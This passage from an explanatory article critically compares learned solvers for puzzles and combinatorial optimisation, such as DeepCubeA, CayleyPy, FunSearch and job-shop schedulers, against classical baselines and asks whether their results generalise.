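DeepCubeA's designers built in knowledge of the cube that is easy to overlook. Agostinelli and colleagues describe their method as working "without any specific domain knowledge", and they did not give DeepCubeA a human solving strategy. But they also list what a new problem must supply: a way to represent positions, the rules for moving, the goal, and the rules for moving in reverse. With these, a program can work backward from the goal to produce training positions of any difficulty. DeepCubeA therefore never had to find the goal by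 exploring, the step that makes the cube so hard for an ordinary agent with a sparse reward.

### Solving the cube without a reward

*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) trains a network without rewards or value updates. The program scrambles a solved cube, and the network learns to predict the last turn from the resulting state. To solve a cube, the program reverses the predicted turn, then has the network predict again from the new state.

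This works even though a random scramble is not usually the shortest route to a position, because short routes are more likely to come up than long ones. For example, a single clockwise turn of the right face gives the same position as three anticlockwise turns. If all 12 turns are equally likely, the one-turn scramble has a probability of 1 in 12 and the three-turn scramble 1 in 1,728. The network learns the probability of each last turn, and these probabilities favour short routes.

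Takano ran a beam search on DeepCubeA's 1,000 test cubes, using almost the same network. A beam search extends a fixed number of the most promising routes by one turn at a time and drops the rest. With a beam of 262,144 routes, the method solved every cube and found a shortest solution for 69.6 per cent. DeepCubeA had found one for 60.3 per cent in the published paper and 65.0 per cent in a later version of the code.

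The efficiency claims need more care. Takano's method generated 4.2 million positions per cube, fewer than DeepCubeA. The paper's reported time of 38.7 seconds is an adjusted figure meant to cancel out differences in hardware and code; the actual time was 484 seconds on a single GPU. Takano also counts 2 billion training examples against DeepCubeA's 10 billion, but each of Takano's is a whole scramble with 26 positions, so the network trained on 52 billion positions. Each DeepCubeA example is a single position, although the network must also evaluate its 12 neighbours.

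Even with these reservations, a high score on the cube doesn't prove that an agent can learn from rewards, because a network trained without rewards did better. This method also needed search, since it solved all 1,000 cubes only with a beam of at least 128 routes. On 7×7 Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, Takano's network found a shortest solution to each of the 500 test boards while following just one route.

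As Takano points out, the method depends on a known goal and reversible moves. A delivery company looking for the shortest route to all its customers has no known solution to scramble, and a knapsack solver doesn't know the best selection in advance either. Success on the cube is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would learn to pack.

### One method, seven separately trained networks

To apply DeepCubeA to other puzzles, Agostinelli and colleagues trained a new network for each one and adjusted the scrambles and the search settings. The claim in the abstract that DeepCubeA "generalizes to other combinatorial puzzles" therefore doesn't mean that an agent trained on the cube could solve a sliding puzzle.

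| Puzzle | Longest training scramble | λ | Positions explored at once | Shortest solution found | DeepCubeA's time | Optimal solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | 30 | 0.6 | 10,000 | 60.3% | 24.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 15 puzzle | 500 | 0.8 | 20,000 | 99.4% | 10.3 s | 0.002 s |
| 24 puzzle | 500 | 0.8 | 20,000 | 97.0% | 19.3 s | 4,240 s |
| 35 puzzle | 1,000 | 0.8 | 20,000 | Unknown | 28.5 s | Too slow to run |
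| 48 puzzle | 1,000 | 0.6 | 20,000 | Unknown | 74.5 s | Too slow to run |
| Lights Out (7×7) | 500 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100% | 3.3 s | Not compared |
| Sokoban | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 | Not reported | 2.4 s | Not compared |

The number in a sliding puzzle's name is its number of tiles. DeepCubeA solved every test instance of every puzzle, which is good evidence that the method is widely applicable. The results don't show whether a network trained on one puzzle can handle another, or even a larger board of the same kind, because every result in the table comes from an in-distribution test.

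The method also needs a person to work out how to generate training positions by working backwards from the goal. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so some moves can't be undone. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore started from a finished level and let the player pull boxes.

The sliding puzzles also show how much the choice of instances affects a comparison with classical solvers. DeepCubeA was about 200 times as fast as the optimal solver on the 24 puzzle, but the optimal solver was about 5,000 times as fast as DeepCubeA on the 15 puzzle. The optimal solver was also faster on the 17 hardest positions of the 15 puzzle, averaging one second to DeepCubeA's 69 seconds. DeepCubeA found a shortest solution for only three of those positions. The result for the three hardest cubes would have suggested the opposite.

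### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent solver, CayleyPy, also uses no rewards. *CayleyPy RL* (2025) describes how the program takes random walks from the solved cube and trains a network to predict, from the position alone, how many steps the walk has taken. The number of steps only roughly indicates the true distance from the solved cube, because turns can cancel out. A variant of the method therefore forbids a turn that immediately reverses the previous one. A beam search then uses the predictions to find a solution.

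*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) reports that CayleyPy finds a shortest solution for more than 98 per cent of 3×3×3 cubes. It is more than 26 times as fast as the most efficient earlier learned solver. It is also the first learned solver for the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes, and its solutions for them are shorter than those of any other available solver, including classical ones. No practical method guarantees a shortest solution at these sizes, so a learned solver can improve on classical programs by finding shorter ones.

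CayleyPy relies heavily on its search, as an experiment in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2026) shows. Morozov and colleagues trained two policies together. One scrambles a solved cube and is trained to reach every position equally often, and the other retraces the route to the solved cube. They proved that both policies use only shortest paths if the average route is as short as possible, and their training approximates this condition by penalising long routes. They then compared their solver with CayleyPy at different beam widths, allowing at most 100 moves per cube.

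| Routes kept at each step | 3×3×3, flow network | 3×3×3, CayleyPy | 4×4×4, flow network | 4×4×4, CayleyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 0% | – | – |
| 8 | 98.4% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 68.7% | 27% | 0% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| 32,768 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 262,144 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a single route, there is no search, and the solver just takes the network's top-ranked move at each step. The flow network solved nearly half of the 3×3×3 cubes this way, while CayleyPy's network solved none. With 262,144 routes, both solved every cube, and their solutions averaged 21.20 and 21.15 turns. A benchmark that reported only the results with 262,144 routes would make the two networks look equally good.

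A likely reason for the gap is that neighbouring positions differ by only one turn in their true distance from the solved state. A small error in estimating that distance can make a player without search choose a wrong move, while a wide beam will probably still contain a good route.

The average of 21.15 turns is also about half a turn above the average shortest solution for random cubes, so CayleyPy can't have found a shortest solution for 98 per cent of the cubes in this comparison. That figure must come from a different configuration.

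The flow network was also faster. At the widest setting in the table, it took 1.7 seconds per 3×3×3 cube, compared with 6.2 for CayleyPy. It rates all 12 moves in one pass, whereas a distance network must evaluate each of the 12 resulting positions. Morozov and colleagues also found some evidence of generalisation to greater depths. Their training routes on the 4×4×4 cube had at most 30 moves, but the solutions averaged more than 50.

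### Symmetry and guarantees

Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, also used the cube's symmetries, as Konen did, but on a larger scale. They trained DeepCubeA's network in the original way and in a version that first rotates the whole cube to a standard orientation, so that the network doesn't have to learn each of the 24 ways to hold a cube separately. The solve rate rose from 61.7 to 97.0 per cent on the 4×4×4 cube and from 42.7 to 83.7 per cent on the 5×5×5 cube. On the 3×3×3 cube it barely changed, from 98.7 to 99.3 per cent.

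According to the appendix, the program in this experiment uses only the 12 quarter turns of the outer faces at every cube size. If you scramble a 4×4×4 cube this way, its inner slices never turn on their own. The two middle pieces of each edge stay together and the centre of each face remains a single colour, so the cube behaves exactly like a 3×3×3 cube with a thicker middle and has the same number of reachable positions. Only the number of stickers that the network has to process grows, from 54 to 96 and then 150. The experiment therefore shows that symmetry helps a network cope with a larger and more repetitive input, not that the agent can solve the real 4×4×4 cube, for which CayleyPy and the flow network use 24 moves.

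Other researchers have tried to train networks that never overestimate, which would restore the guarantee that DeepCubeA gave up. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) trained small networks to reproduce pattern databases, using a loss function that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. For the table of corner positions, the network took up 1.9 MB instead of 44 MB and gave the same average estimate as the table. It overestimated about 26 of the 88 million positions, or 3 in 10 million, compared with 2 in 1,000 with an ordinary loss function.

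This is an impressive compression, but a strict guarantee requires that the network never overestimate a distance, and for a table of seven edge pieces it still did so for about 10,000 positions. The task also differs from DeepCubeA's because the table already contained the exact distances, so the network did not have to discover them.

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, tried to train a network not to overestimate the distance to the solution, without using exact distances, mainly on the 2×2×2 cube. The method lowers every training target a little, penalises overestimates heavily and finally subtracts a safety margin. This caution reduced the share of cubes solved within a limit of 1,000 explored positions to 58 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for an ordinary network.

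Sahay reports no overestimates of the cube's distance from solved, but the check for them can miss some. It compares the network's estimate with the number of scrambling turns, which may be larger than the true distance. If a cube is scrambled with 10 random turns but is only 8 turns from solved, an estimate of 9 passes the check even though it is too high. On the 3×3×3 cube, Sahay tested the method only on scrambles of up to six turns.

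### The robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand's fingers without dropping it. Kociemba's algorithm chose the turns, although the paper's title suggests that the network also worked out the solution.

OpenAI's scoring method confirms that the test measured dexterity. The hand started with a solved cube and had to perform a fixed scramble of 26 face rotations, along with 17 flips of the whole cube to bring the right face into reach. OpenAI treated this as equivalent to solving a cube because the sequence is equally difficult for the fingers in either direction. In ten trials, the hand got through at least half of the sequence six times and completed it twice. OpenAI therefore reported success rates of 60 per cent for a cube that needs 15 rotations and 20 per cent for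 one that needs 26.

*Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand*, a smaller project than OpenAI's and also from 2019, explicitly separates planning from manipulation. A conventional solver plans the moves for a 2×2×2 cube, and a learned controller moves a simulated hand to carry them out. The system solved 90.3 per cent of 1,400 cubes. That rate is much higher than OpenAI's, but the cube was simpler and the hand existed only in a simulator.

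Neither percentage can be compared with DeepCubeA's 100 per cent, because the two systems' results measure different abilities. An OpenAI trial failed only if the hand dropped the cube or took more than 128 seconds over a single rotation or flip.

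## How good is a packing, knapsack or scheduling score beside a classical solver?

Random play almost never solves a Rubik's cube, so even one solved cube is a sign that the solver works. Random play does much better on knapsack and packing problems, because any legal selection is worth something. In Jumanji's standard knapsack, a policy that picks at random among the items that still fit packs about 27 of the 50 items. Items are worth half a point each on average, so it scores 13 or 14 points, while the best selection is worth about 20. An agent that scores 16 points beats random play by almost a fifth but is still a fifth below the best selection.

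Comparing an agent with random play can show that it has learned something, but we need classical solvers to judge whether its answers are good.

### The yardsticks and their budgets

| Yardstick | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Takes the most attractive option at each step | A quick answer, usually with no guarantee of quality |
| Dispatching rule | Whenever a machine is free, starts the waiting job with the highest priority | A schedule in under a second |
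| Exact solver | Covers all possibilities but rules out large groups of them at once | The best answer with a proof or, if time runs out, the best so far and a limit on how much better the optimum could be |
| Specialised heuristic | Improves complete solutions with techniques designed for one problem | Very good answers, usually without proof |

Most exact solvers for these problems use integer programming or constraint programming. An integer program is a set of formulas whose variables must be whole numbers, like the xᵢ in the knapsack problem. A constraint program lists rules, such as "no machine can process two operations at once", and the solver removes every start time that would break one of them.

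A comparison is fair only if both methods get similar time, hardware and preparation. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that many earlier studies did not meet this standard. Researchers often ran the classical solver on a single processor thread while the neural network had a whole GPU. They also left the solver at its default settings, although they could have tuned it on the instances used to train the network.

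Some studies left out the strongest solvers. Many papers on delivery routes used Google's OR-Tools as the classical baseline, but it is far behind the best routing programs. OR-Tools is one of the best solvers available for job shops, so whether it is a strong baseline depends on the problem.

### Knapsacks: sorting the items is hard to beat

In the earlier four-item example, the bag holds a weight of 10. Item A has a weight of 6 and a value of 8, B has 5 and 6, C has 5 and 5, and D has 3 and 2. The value-per-weight rule selects A and D, for a total value of 10, while the best selection, B and C, is worth 11.

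An exact solver can prove that 11 is the best possible value without trying every selection. If it were allowed to cut items, it would pack A and four fifths of B, worth 8 + 4.8 = 12.8. No legal selection can be worth more than that. The solver then considers B both ways:

- With B in the bag, A no longer fits. The best addition is C, for a total of 11.
- Without B but with C, the best filling is five sixths of A, for a total of 11.67. Since all the values are whole numbers, a legal selection can reach 11 at most.
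- Without B and C, only A and D remain, for a total of 10.

No branch can beat 11, so the search ends. This method is called branch and bound, and integer-programming solvers such as Gurobi build on it.

The same bound explains why greedy packing does so well on random items. It can fall short of the optimum by at most the value of the slice it would have cut from the first item that doesn't fit. In the four-item bag, that slice is worth 4.8 out of 12.8, so the guarantee is weak. In a typical instance from Jumanji's generator, the first item that doesn't fit weighs no more than 1 and is worth about 0.75 per unit of weight. The slice is therefore worth less than 0.75 points out of about 20, which puts greedy packing within 4 per cent of the optimum. An agent with an optimality gap of 4 per cent on this benchmark may be no better than greedy packing.

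Hubbs and colleagues published such a comparison for the three knapsack problems in OR-Gym. The table gives average values over 100 episodes, also expressed as percentages of the integer program's result.

| Problem | Learned policy | Heuristic | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary knapsack | 1,072 (76%) | 1,368 (96%) | 1,419 |
| Bounded knapsack | 2,434 (90%) | 2,627 (97%) | 2,696 |
| Online knapsack | 309 (58%) | 262 (49%) | 531 |

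In the first two rows, the heuristic is the greedy value-per-weight rule. Hubbs and colleagues write that the learned policy "comes close to the heuristics and optimal solutions" there. That is generous for the binary knapsack, where the policy's gap of 24 per cent is more than six times the greedy rule's. The greedy rule and the integer program also gave identical results in all 100 episodes, which suggests that every episode used the same items. If so, the agent fell well short on the same items it had trained on.

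The learned policy did beat the heuristic on the online knapsack, where items arrive one at a time, but that heuristic, TwoBins, is a weak baseline. It chooses at random between accepting every item that fits from the start and doing so only after skipping a bagful of items. Either way, it ignores the items' values. The limit on episode length hurt it further, because the items often ran out before the bag was full. A stronger baseline would accept any item whose value per unit of weight exceeds a fixed threshold. The integer program's score of 531 isn't a fair target either, since finding the optimal selection requires the full list of items in advance.

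### Hard for which method?

The greedy rule does well on knapsack problems with random items, but it is easy to construct one where it fails. Suppose the bag holds 100 and there are two items, one with weight 1 and value 2, the other with weight 100 and value 100. The greedy rule takes the small item, has no room for the large one, and scores 2 out of a possible 100. An exact solver immediately finds that taking the large item is best.

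Other knapsacks are easy for the greedy rule but hard for plain branch and bound, an exact method. One example has 50 items, each with weight 2 and value 2, and a weight limit of 49. Any 24 items make an optimal bag worth 48, so even random play succeeds. But the upper bound, which allows items to be cut, is 49, and it stays at 49 whichever of the first 24 items are included. Plain branch and bound would therefore have to go through 2²⁴ (more than 16 million) combinations of those choices to prove that 48 is optimal. Dynamic programming needs a table of only about 2,500 cells, and a solver that checks for common factors could rule out an odd total.

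The number of items is a poor guide to how hard a knapsack instance is. A benchmark can distinguish a capable agent from a greedy rule that takes items in sorted order only if its generator produces instances on which that rule does badly. The simplest way to check is to run the rule on them.

### Bin packing: a learned policy and some evolved rules

In online bin packing, the solver has to place each item before the next one arrives. Two common baselines are First Fit, which puts the item into the first open bin with room, and Best Fit, which puts it into the fullest open bin with room. Suppose the bins hold 10 and items of size 6, 7, 3 and 4 arrive in that order. The 6 and the 7 need separate bins. First Fit puts the 3 with the 6, and the 4 then needs a third bin. Best Fit puts the 3 with the 7, which leaves room for the 4 with the 6, so it needs only two bins.

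OR-Gym's virtual-machine task is a problem of this type. The reward is negative and reflects the unused capacity of the physical machines that are switched on. With an action mask, the learned policy averaged −511 over 100 simulated days, compared with −556 for First Fit. An integer program that replanned the rest of the day after every arrival reached −439. Individual days varied by about 110 points, so the policy's 45-point lead over First Fit is about three standard errors and unlikely to be luck. Without the mask, the agent averaged −1,040 because it learned to overload a machine quickly, which ended the day with a penalty of 1,000.

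First Fit is a modest baseline, and the result covers only one source of demand. A larger test shows how much that can matter, using the same benchmark problem but with packing rules found by program search rather than reinforcement learning. In FunSearch, the best-known such system, a language model writes short functions that score the open bins for each new item. The system tests the functions on sample instances and returns the best ones to the model, which writes new versions. FunSearch's rules beat Best Fit and First Fit on the instances in its original tests, and a later system, EoH, improved on them.

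Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, point out that those tests were narrow. EoH was tested on 30 instances, with item sizes drawn from a single Weibull distribution, a skewed curve common in models of industrial data. Sim and colleagues ran five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best Fit, one of the hand-made rules, came first overall and won or tied on ten of the datasets.

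One FunSearch rule came second overall without winning any dataset outright. Another was the sole winner on one dataset but came eighth overall. A third, evolved on Weibull instances, was the worst of the ten on every dataset. An EoH rule also evolved on Weibull data came fourth overall and won on the only Weibull dataset in the test, although that dataset used a different Weibull distribution from the rule's training data.

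The code of the second-placed rule suggests why such functions may not transfer. It scores each bin by the space that would remain, using fixed thresholds such as 3, 5 and 7 units, and any remaining space above the last threshold scores 0.99. That may suit bins of the size the rule evolved on, but the bins in the 12 datasets hold between 50 and 1.5 million units. In the largest bins, the remaining space is nearly always above the last threshold, so nearly every bin gets the same score.

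Sim and colleagues measured waste against a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the bin size. This can exaggerate the gap to the optimum. For example, five items of size 6 total 30, enough to fill three bins of size 10, but no two fit together, so they need five bins. The problem affects all ten rules equally and doesn't change their order.

Evolved rules may still be worth having for a company whose orders are always similar. Sim and colleagues cite an estimated cost of 800 to 1,400 dollars for one FunSearch run, while Best Fit is free. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) says that, as far as its authors know, no one had yet examined why evolved rules beat the baselines where they do.

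### Job shops: dispatching, swapping and proving

A small example from *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (Ariño Fernández, 2025) shows how classical scheduling methods differ. A furniture workshop has to make three pieces using one cutting machine, one sanding machine and one assembly station.

| Job | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Cut, 2 hours | Sand, 2 hours | Assemble, 2 hours |
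| Chair | Cut, 1 hour | Sand, 1 hour | Assemble, 1 hour |
| Cabinet | Cut, 2 hours | Assemble, 3 hours | Sand, 3 hours |

One dispatching rule always starts the shortest available operation. The chair then goes first and the cabinet last, so the makespan is 13 hours. Another rule, most work remaining, gives priority to the job with the most hours left. The cabinet then goes first, and the makespan falls to 11 hours.

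In that second schedule, the cabinet occupies the sanding machine from hour 6 to hour 9 while the chair waits. The chair needs the machine for only an hour, so if it goes first, the cabinet and the whole schedule finish at hour 10. An improvement heuristic searches a complete schedule for swaps like this one.

A constraint solver can prove that no schedule finishes in nine hours. The cabinet would have to start sanding by hour 6, and the table and chair would have to be sanded before then, because either would miss the deadline if it were sanded after the cabinet. No order at the cutting machine allows that, so ten hours is the optimum.

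*A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin, 2021) compared a learned scheduler with these methods on ten well-known instances by Éric Taillard and five from another set by Demirkol and colleagues. Each instance has 30 jobs and 20 machines. The optimal makespans were not known, so the gaps in the table are measured from the best schedules in the literature.

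| Method | Taillard, average makespan | Gap | Demirkol, average makespan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known schedule | 1,948 | – | 3,775 | – |
| OR-Tools (constraint programming) | 2,058 | 6% | 3,954 | 5% |
| Tassel's agent | 2,203 | 13% | 4,211 | 12% |
| Most work remaining | 2,449 | 26% | 4,712 | 25% |
| First in, first out | 2,549 | 31% | 4,865 | 29% |
| L2D, a learned dispatcher from 2020 | 2,604 | 34% | 5,036 | 33% |

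The agent beat both dispatching rules on all 15 instances, but it trained for ten minutes on each, while the rules ran once, in less than a second. OR-Tools beat the agent on all 15. The agent's score is the makespan of the best schedule it found during training, so the method is a search that uses reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't show how a trained policy would handle a new order. L2D had a harder task because it trained only on random instances and had to schedule Taillard's without practicing on them.

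The agent's measured advantage also depends on how the baseline is implemented. The most-work-remaining rule produced schedules averaging 2,449 in this environment, which removes some poor moves in advance, but 3,193 in the earlier study that introduced L2D. The same agent's schedules are 10 per cent shorter than the first figure and would be 31 per cent shorter than the second.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Improvement Heuristic for Job Shop Scheduling* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to improve a complete schedule built by a dispatching rule. The network swaps neighbouring operations on the critical path, the chain of operations that determines the makespan. It picks each swap directly, whereas a conventional improvement heuristic has to evaluate every candidate. It was trained on random instances with at most 20 jobs and 15 machines. The table shows the gap to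 the best known schedule and the time per instance on four sizes of Taillard's instances. CP-SAT, the constraint solver in OR-Tools, had a limit of one hour.

| Jobs × machines | L2D | Learned swaps (5,000 steps) | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 24.7%, 0.4 s | 6.2%, 92 s | 0.1%, 7.7 min |
| 30 × 20 | 32.9%, 1.5 s | 12.6%, 2.4 min | 2.8%, 1 h |
| 50 × 20 | 23.9%, 3.6 s | 6.5%, 3.8 min | 2.8%, 0.9 h |
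| 100 × 20 | 12.9%, 28 s | 3.0%, 8.4 min | 3.9%, 1 h |

The learned method was ahead only at the largest size. Its lead grew on random instances with 200 to 1,000 jobs, where its makespans after one to four minutes were 16 to 24 per cent shorter than CP-SAT's after an hour. This is a real advantage over a general exact solver, which struggles to find good schedules at that size. However, some of the lead may come from the dispatching rule that supplied the first schedule, and the comparison at that size didn't include a specialised heuristic.

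Zhang and colleagues compared their learned method with tabu search on the smaller benchmarks. Tabu search improves a schedule by swaps and temporarily forbids moves that would undo recent ones. It found slightly better schedules when each method had 5,000 steps, but the learned method did when each had 90 seconds. To make the two comparable, Zhang and colleagues had replaced the tabu search's own set of possible swaps with the one their method used, so the test shows that the learned method chooses well among those swaps, but not that it beats tabu search at its best.

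Newer work suggests that learned schedulers can still improve. In 2025, Ariño Fernández trained several dispatchers to imitate optimal schedules. One used only the features of individual tasks, with no information about how the tasks are connected, yet it beat several published dispatchers that process those connections with graph neural networks. The choice of input features may therefore explain some of the differences that researchers had attributed to network design.

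### Does the network do the work?

When a learned solver includes classical parts, you can't tell from a good score alone which part was responsible. Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) examined this in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* for the maximum independent set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. In a well-known solver from 2018, a neural network estimates how likely each point is to belong to the set, and these estimates guide a tree search. The solver also uses two techniques from KaMIS, a specialised classical program, one to simplify the network of points before the search and the other to improve the result afterwards.

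Böther and colleagues replaced the neural network's estimates with random numbers. On 500 hard instances, their version of the solver found sets averaging 426.25 points with the trained network, and 426.48 with random numbers and two further refinements to the search. Without the borrowed techniques, the trained network found a solution for only 2 of the 500 instances in the time allowed, although it had trained on instances of this kind. KaMIS alone found solutions of similar quality and was usually faster.

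The same test gave the opposite result for *Learning What to Defer*, a solver that uses reinforcement learning. Its solutions became noticeably worse with random numbers, so its network had learned something useful. On one standard set of graphs, it took an average of 4 seconds to find its solution, while KaMIS took 121. A random baseline is much more informative here than in the knapsack example, because everything else in the solver stays the same.

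In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two other problems by removing the learned part from a solver and measuring the gap again.

| Problem | Simple method alone | With a neural network | Best classical solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman (easy set) | 20.09% | 4.19% | 0.03% |
| Facility location (easy set) | 6.50% | 3.22% | 0.00% |

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Facility location is to choose which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves. The network clearly helped on both problems, but the classical solver it improved was not the best available. Feng and colleagues do not establish whether a network would help a strong solver as much.

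Gurobi's 0.00 per cent on facility location doesn't show how far it was from the true optimum, because it was compared with its own earlier answers. The published reference solutions were out of date, so Feng and colleagues ran Gurobi for up to two hours to produce new ones. This doesn't affect Gurobi's lead over the neural solver.

### The picture in FrontierCO

FrontierCO covers eight problems, including a version of job-shop scheduling in which several machines can perform the same operation. Feng and colleagues took the test instances from competitions and public collections rather than generating them. They divided the instances into an easy set, which current classical solvers handle well, and a hard set, many of which have no known optimal solution. They compared 16 machine-learning solvers with the best classical solver for each problem. Every solver had one processor core and up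 to an hour per instance, and the neural solvers also had a GPU. A missing or illegal solution counted as a gap of 100 per cent.

The classical solvers were well ahead overall, by more than earlier benchmarks had suggested. LEHD, a neural solver for the travelling salesman problem, had a reported gap of 0.72 per cent on a standard set of random instances. Its gap was 10 per cent on FrontierCO's easy set and 77 per cent on the hard set. LEHD builds a tour one city at a time, so it couldn't finish a tour of the largest instance, which has 10 million cities, within the hour. Neural solvers also ran out of memory on four of the eight problems.

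Feng and colleagues also tested three systems in which a language model writes and revises a solver program. The best had an average gap of 7 per cent on the easy sets and 19 per cent on the hard ones. Two of the programs did beat the classical solvers, one finding better solutions than KaMIS on the easy independent-set instances and the other beating the best routing solver on the hard delivery-route instances. Both combined known classical techniques. These results are for language models available in 2025 and may well understate what current ones can do.

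### Where learned solvers have an advantage

Liu and colleagues compared three learned solvers with three classical ones on travelling-salesman instances of 50 to 10,000 cities, and gave the classical solvers 32 processor threads to offset the learned solvers' GPU. The classical solvers found better tours at every size and for every type of map. Two of them found the optimal tour for every test instance with 50 or 100 cities.

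But a company may not need the optimal tour. Liu and colleagues also stopped the classical solvers once their tours matched those of the learned solvers that build a tour city by city. On small random maps, the learned solvers used at most about a tenth of the time and electricity that the classical solvers needed to reach that point. This advantage was limited to small maps, and the learned solvers' tours were worse when the cities formed clusters.

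These savings don't include training time. If training takes T seconds and the learned solver saves s seconds on each instance, it breaks even after T/s instances. With 36 hours of training and a saving of 9 seconds, that is 14,400 instances. A delivery company with thousands of similar routes a day would reach that number within a week or two, while a factory that makes one schedule a day would need almost 40 years.

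In *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles*, Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to produce many sets of scores at once. A simple classical algorithm turns each set into a legal solution, and the program keeps the best one. They report competitive solutions with little computation, including on graphs with millions of points. The method does not use reinforcement learning, whose training signal they describe as often noisy.

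Reinforcement learning may also have an advantage under uncertainty, because an exact solver can't optimise over items or orders that it doesn't know about yet. OR-Gym's supply-chain task tests this by having a retailer and its suppliers decide every day how much stock to order without knowing the coming demand. Over 30 days, the learned policy earned an average profit of 438.8, while the better of two methods that keep stock at fixed target levels earned 388.0. The learned policy lost to a linear program (an optimisation model without whole-number restrictions), which earned 508.0 by assuming average demand and replanning the remaining days each morning. With perfect knowledge of demand, the profit would have been 546.8. The linear program needed to know the probabilities of different levels of demand, which a real company might have to estimate, whereas the agent learned from simulated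 experience.

Learned components can also guide a classical solver. The best learned solver in Liu and colleagues' study, NeuroLKH, uses a network to suggest which roads between cities to consider, then runs LKH, a leading classical program for the travelling salesman problem. On three of the four sets of small instances, NeuroLKH's average gap was about a tenth of LKH's. This is a stronger result than FrontierCO's two examples because the network improved a solver that was already very good. However, NeuroLKH learned from solved examples, so its success is evidence for neural guidance but not specifically for reinforcement learning.

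## Does success carry over to larger, harder or different instances?

A delivery company recovers the cost of training a solver only if the solver also works on future routes, which will differ from the training routes. Researchers use "generalise" for several kinds of difference. Schröder, Kastius and Schlosser (2026) report in *A comparison of state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* that some algorithms for the travelling salesman problem generalise both to other input data and to other numbers of cities. An agent could succeed at one and fail at the other, so researchers need to test each separately.

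| The agent can solve | Test that supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | In-distribution test | DeepCubeA on 1,000 new cubes |
| Larger instances | Size extrapolation | Training on 5×5 puzzles, testing on 20×20 |
| Harder instances of the same size | Instances that need longer solutions or harder deductions than any in training | Lights Out boards that need more presses |
| Instances from another source | Distribution shift | Training on random maps, testing on points from chip layouts |
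| Another puzzle | A puzzle absent from training, without retraining | Training on Sudoku, testing on Sokoban |

### New instances from the same generator

If a generator almost never repeats an instance, an agent that has only memorized the solutions to its training instances will fail an in-distribution test. Jumanji's knapsack generator draws random weights and values, so practically every instance is new. An agent that does well on them must have learned some rule, but that rule may work only on instances from the same generator.

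One example is the earlier threshold rule for Jumanji's standard knapsack, which packs every item worth more than 0.75 times its weight. Halving all the values leaves the best selection unchanged, but the rule then takes about 17 items instead of 31, fills 30 per cent of the bag and collects a little over half of the value it could have. An agent with this rule would still pass an in-distribution test on a million new knapsacks.

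Agents can still memorise puzzles when the grids are so small that few distinct puzzles exist. Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpolation*, drew up to 500,000 random puzzles of each size and counted the distinct ones. They found only 176 for Net, a wiring puzzle, at 3×3 and 240 for Tents at 4×4, but more than 85,000 for Tents at 5×5. In their first experiments, agents trained on very small puzzles overfitted and did not generalise to larger ones at all. They therefore trained each agent at the smallest size with at least 40,000 distinct puzzles.

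### Routes through chip layouts

Bonnet and colleagues used Jumanji's replaceable generators to test a distribution shift. They trained two A2C agents with the same network on the travelling salesman problem, each for 300 million steps. One agent trained only on maps with cities scattered evenly at random. The other also trained on three more kinds of map, with cities in a cluster, pushed towards a line, or pushed away from a point.

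The test maps came from a public collection of 102 chip layouts with between 131 and 744,710 points each. Bonnet and colleagues drew 50 random points from each layout ten times, giving 1,020 maps. The agent trained on four generators produced tours with an average length of 5.815, and the agent trained on one generator produced longer ones. The two agents did about equally well on evenly scattered cities, so the more varied training helped on an unfamiliar source without measurably worsening results on the familiar one.

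This is good evidence for varied training, but the test was less demanding than "real-world instances" suggests. Fifty points chosen at random from a chip layout preserve its rough outline but lose its fine pattern, such as long rows of evenly spaced points. The 1,020 maps also come from only 102 layouts, so they are less varied than maps from 1,020 different layouts would be. Classical solvers can easily find the best possible tour for 50 cities, but a tour length of 5.815 doesn't show how close the agent came to it.

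It is also unclear which claim the experiment tests. The main text gives the size of both agents' training maps as 50 cities, but the appendix gives 20. If the appendix is right, the test maps were both larger and from a new source, so the result can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### A new agent for every difficulty

In a second experiment, Bonnet and colleagues made three Jumanji environments gradually harder. They measured the share of wires connected in Connector, the share of the container filled in bin packing and the share of cubes solved in Rubik's Cube.

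| Environment | Setting | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | 10×10 grid, 2 wires | 98.3% |
| Connector | 10×10 grid, 10 wires | 88.5% |
| Connector | 14×14 grid, 14 wires | 78.5% |
| Bin packing | 10 items | 99.3% |
| Bin packing | 20 items | 93.4% |
| Bin packing | 30 items | 87.0% |
| Rubik's cube, 3×3×3 | 3 scrambling turns | 98.7% |
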